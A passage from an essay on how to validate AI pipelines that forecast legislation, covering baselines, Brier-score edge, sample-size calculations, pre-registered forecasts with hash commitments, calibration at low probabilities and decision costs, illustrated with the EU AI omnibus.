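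Questions that stay open after the real decision cause the opposite problem. Good Judgment Open's moratorium question ran for 209 days, but the Senate removed the provision on day 25. Someone who forecast 40 percent until then and 1 percent afterwards would have an excellent-looking average daily squared error of 0.019. Before the vote, when the forecast could have been useful, the squared error was 0.16.

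Validation also needs a rule for questions that a system declines to answer. Suppose the invented pipeline had refused to answer on the first two dates because no proposal existed yet. Averaging only the other five would lower its score from 0.30 to 0.09, while filling the gaps with a baseline forecast of 10 percent would keep it at 0.30. Comparing systems only on questions that all of them answered, as Liptay and colleagues did when technical failures left one model missing 117 forecasts, is reasonable if the failures are unrelated to the subject. Refusals on political questions are related to the subject, so a test on legislation should use the filled-in score as its main result.

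### Four baselines, in order

The first baseline is the base rate by stage and jurisdiction, because it takes almost no work to compute. For the omnibus on 20 November, the reference class would be Commission proposals with about eight months left before a deadline. On 8 May, it would be proposals on which negotiators had reached a deal, and the EU probably adopts nearly all of those. A baseline that ignored the stage would give the pipeline credit for noticing the deal, which anyone could do by checking the official register.

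The next baseline is a statistical model that combines the stage with other features, such as the time left and who proposed the measure. For Congress, a researcher could retrain a model like Nay's on past bills. For the EU, they would probably have to build one from records of past procedures. If the pipeline cannot beat this model, its news reading does not improve on a forecast made from public data alone.

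A market price or crowd forecast from the same day comes third. Most measures have no market, so a researcher may need to ask a few specialists for a probability on each forecast date. Ordinary commentary is a weaker substitute. Ropes & Gray's expectations in April and Morgan Lewis's in June were both right about the timing, but neither firm gave a probability.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, a benchmark built on prediction markets, define an agent's edge as the market's Brier score minus the agent's. An agent that copies the price has an edge of exactly zero. Because both forecasters face the same events, the uncertainty term in Murphy's decomposition cancels out:

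$$\text{edge} = (\text{RES}_{\text{agent}} - \text{RES}_{\text{market}}) + (\text{REL}_{\text{market}} - \text{REL}_{\text{agent}}),$$

where RES is resolution and REL is reliability. An agent can therefore beat the market by separating successes from failures better or by stating better calibrated probabilities. For a law firm choosing which bills to read, the first kind of advantage is worth more, because recalibration can often supply the second.

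The last baseline is the same model without search. Comparing the two measures how much the research contributes, and in a backtest it also helps detect whether the model remembers outcomes from its training data. Everything else should stay the same, including the prompt, because changing the prompt can also affect accuracy. Liptay and colleagues found that a detailed prompt with forecasting advice improved Gemini 3.1 Pro's Brier score from 0.141 to 0.129 when it worked from prepared research, but made no difference to Claude Opus 4.6 when it did its own research. If the prompt changed when search was removed, the effect of one could be mistaken for the effect of the other.

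### How many questions a test needs

Suppose a researcher wants to detect a difference of 0.01 between two Brier scores, with an 80 percent chance of finding it if it exists and a 5 percent chance of a false positive. For each question, take the difference between the two squared errors. If those differences have a standard deviation $\sigma$, the number of independent questions is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2},$$

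where $\Delta$ is the difference to detect. With $\sigma = 0.10$ and $\Delta = 0.01$, this is 7.84 × 0.01 / 0.0001, or 784.

Questions about the same measure are not independent. If the omnibus had failed, most of the answers in the first table would have changed. With $m$ questions per measure and a correlation $\rho$ between them, the required number of questions is multiplied by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With five questions per measure and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2, so the test needs about 1,725 questions on 345 measures.

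The assumed standard deviation matters more than the correlation. The confidence intervals that Liptay and colleagues report imply values between about 0.085 and 0.20, depending on which two forecasters they compared:

| Standard deviation | Independent questions | Five linked questions per measure | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 784 | 1,725 | 345 |
| 0.15 | 1,764 | 3,881 | 777 |
| 0.20 | 3,136 | 6,900 | 1,380 |

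Two versions of one pipeline tend to make similar errors, so a standard deviation of 0.10 may suit them. Comparing different models often requires a larger sample. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov derive the standard deviation from the gap between the agent's forecast and the market's. It is 0.15 with a typical gap of 15 points and even odds, and they calculate a required sample of 1,392 predictions because they use a one-sided test. They also simulated three agents with true edges of less than 0.01 over the market, and none had a statistically significant lead after about 350 predictions.

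These numbers are hard to reach with enacted AI laws. Le and colleagues cite a count of 14 enacted bills among 558 AI bills in Congress. If a pipeline flagged 10 of those 14 in advance, its recall would be 71 percent, but the 95 percent interval would run from about 42 to 92 percent, too wide to distinguish a mediocre system from an excellent one.

When few bills become law, a test also has to detect a smaller difference between forecasts. In the worked example with 1,000 bills, the forecaster who found 15 of the 25 future laws in a list of 50 had a Brier score only 0.004 better than the constant forecast. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 1,700 independent bills, roughly three times the number of AI bills in that count.

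A test therefore has to score stages, dates and provisions as well as enactment. Committee votes happen more often than enactments, forecast dates can be too early or too late, and questions about provisions can have both yes and no answers within a single law, as those on machinery and medical devices did in the omnibus. Each extra question on the same bill adds less information because the answers are correlated. With a correlation of 0.3, five questions on each of 558 bills are equivalent to about 1,270 independent questions, and ten on each are equivalent to about 1,510. Many of the extra questions would also be trivial, since a bill that dies in committee gets a no on every later stage. Adding measures from other jurisdictions would help more than adding questions on the same bills.

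The analysis also has to account for the links between questions about the same measure. A researcher can calculate a confidence interval by resampling whole measures, with all their questions and forecast dates, thousands of times. Resampling individual questions would make the interval too narrow. Measures from the same legislature and political year are also linked, so a test that covers several legislatures is safer.

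### Registering forecasts in advance

Prospective registration means publicly committing to a test's design before the outcomes occur. The record should contain the questions and their resolution criteria, the forecast dates, the exact model versions and prompts, the baselines, the rule for handling refusals, the planned number of questions and the measure that will decide the result. Without registration, a researcher who tries three weightings, four subsets and two scoring rules can nearly always find a combination in which the pipeline beats the baselines.

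The forecasts need a reliable timestamp too. In Foresight Arena, an agent first submits a hash, a short code computed from its forecasts and a random secret. Nobody can read the forecasts from the hash, but changing them later would produce a different hash. After the deadline, the agent publishes the forecasts and the secret, and software checks that they match the hash. Keeping the forecasts hidden until then also stops agents from copying each other. A company could do this without a blockchain by sending the hash to an outside auditor on each forecast date and keeping its forecasts private until the question resolves.

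A timestamp cannot prevent selective reporting. Anyone with an address on the network can enter Foresight Arena, so a developer could register 20 agents and advertise the best. If all 20 were as good as the market and made independent errors, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one would appear to beat it at the 5 percent significance level. The registration should therefore list every system the developer enters, and a forecast the developer never reveals should count as a refusal. If a provider replaces the model during the test, the new version should start its own record.

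### Low probabilities and the cost of errors

The Brier score hardly distinguishes a 1 percent forecast from a 4 percent one. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, the crowd gave federal AI legislation about a 4 percent chance at the start of May 2025 and 1 percent by December. The question resolved no, so the squared errors were 0.0016 and 0.0001.

A better check is to group the low forecasts into narrow bands, such as under 1 percent, 1 to 2 percent and 2 to 5 percent, and compare the expected number of successes in each band with the actual number. If a pipeline gives 500 bills a 1 percent chance each and 12 become law, the forecasts are almost certainly too low, because a true rate of 1 percent would produce 12 or more laws only about 0.5 percent of the time. With 100 bills, three laws instead of the expected one would be weak evidence, because three or more would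 pass by chance about 8 percent of the time. Checking calibration at low probabilities therefore requires hundreds of ordinary bills, most of which no forecasting site would ask about.

Whether an error matters also depends on the decision. Suppose that preparing for a new law costs a company €20,000 and being unprepared costs it €500,000. It should prepare whenever the chance of the law exceeds 20,000 / 500,000, or 4 percent. Confusing 1 percent with 3 percent costs this company nothing, while confusing 3 percent with 6 percent changes what it does. For 100 bills, of which three become law, the costs would be:

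| Policy | Bills prepared for | Laws missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare for every bill | 100 | 0 | €2,000,000 |
| Prepare for none | 0 | 3 | €1,500,000 |
| Follow the pipeline | 12 | 1 | €740,000 |
| Perfect foresight | 3 | 0 | €60,000 |

The pipeline captures about 53 percent of the possible saving over the better of the two simple policies, even though ten of its 12 alarms are false. An executive can understand this share of the saving more easily than a Brier score, but a test should still report the Brier score because users have different thresholds. If a false alarm costs $c$ and a missed law costs $1-c$, averaging the cost over every $c$ from 0 to 1 gives half the squared error. The Brier score therefore weights all thresholds equally, which suits a general comparison but not a company whose threshold is 4 percent. That company should register its threshold along with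 its forecasts.

The same reasoning applies to the omnibus. Suppose rushing to comply by 2 August 2026 would have cost a firm €200,000, and missing a deadline that still applied would have cost it €2 million. The firm should have kept preparing for that date until the chance that the duties would start on time fell below 10 percent. In the invented forecasts, that chance was 15 percent on 15 April, 35 percent after the talks failed and 5 percent on 8 May, so the firm could have stopped rushing after the deal. Morgan Lewis still advised companies to continue preparing, because the duties would take effect later. Early work keeps some of its value when duties are only delayed, so a false alarm would have cost the firm less than €200,000 and its threshold would have been below 10 percent.

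### The objection that laws take too long

A prospective test of legislative forecasts can include questions on intermediate steps, because a test that waits for the final outcome may finish after the model in it is obsolete. The EU's AI omnibus took 250 days from proposal to entry into force, even though the August deadline made it move unusually fast. But it passed at least eleven dated steps between 13 March and 27 July 2026, and a question on each would have resolved within weeks. Besides the main votes, these steps included member states' ambassadors approving the deal on 13 May (Agence Europe, *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package*, 2026) and a committee vote of 93 to 4 on 2 June (Agence Europe, *Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light*, 2026).

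A researcher can also enrol new measures continuously. At 30 a month, a test would reach 345 measures in just under a year, and questions due within three months would all have resolved about three months later. Detecting a larger advantage, of 0.02, takes a quarter as many questions, about 431 on 86 measures, which is three months of enrolment. A company comparing a pipeline with a simple base rate might hope for a difference of that size, but the difference between two good pipelines would probably be smaller and take longer to detect.

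The saved questions and evidence can also be used to test the next model, but a short test cannot validate a long-range forecast. For example, a pipeline can already estimate whether the duties for standalone systems will start on 2 December 2027. A related question, whether the Commission will propose another delay by June 2027, would give an earlier indication. But unless the EU moves the date again, nobody can score the original forecast until the duties are due to start.
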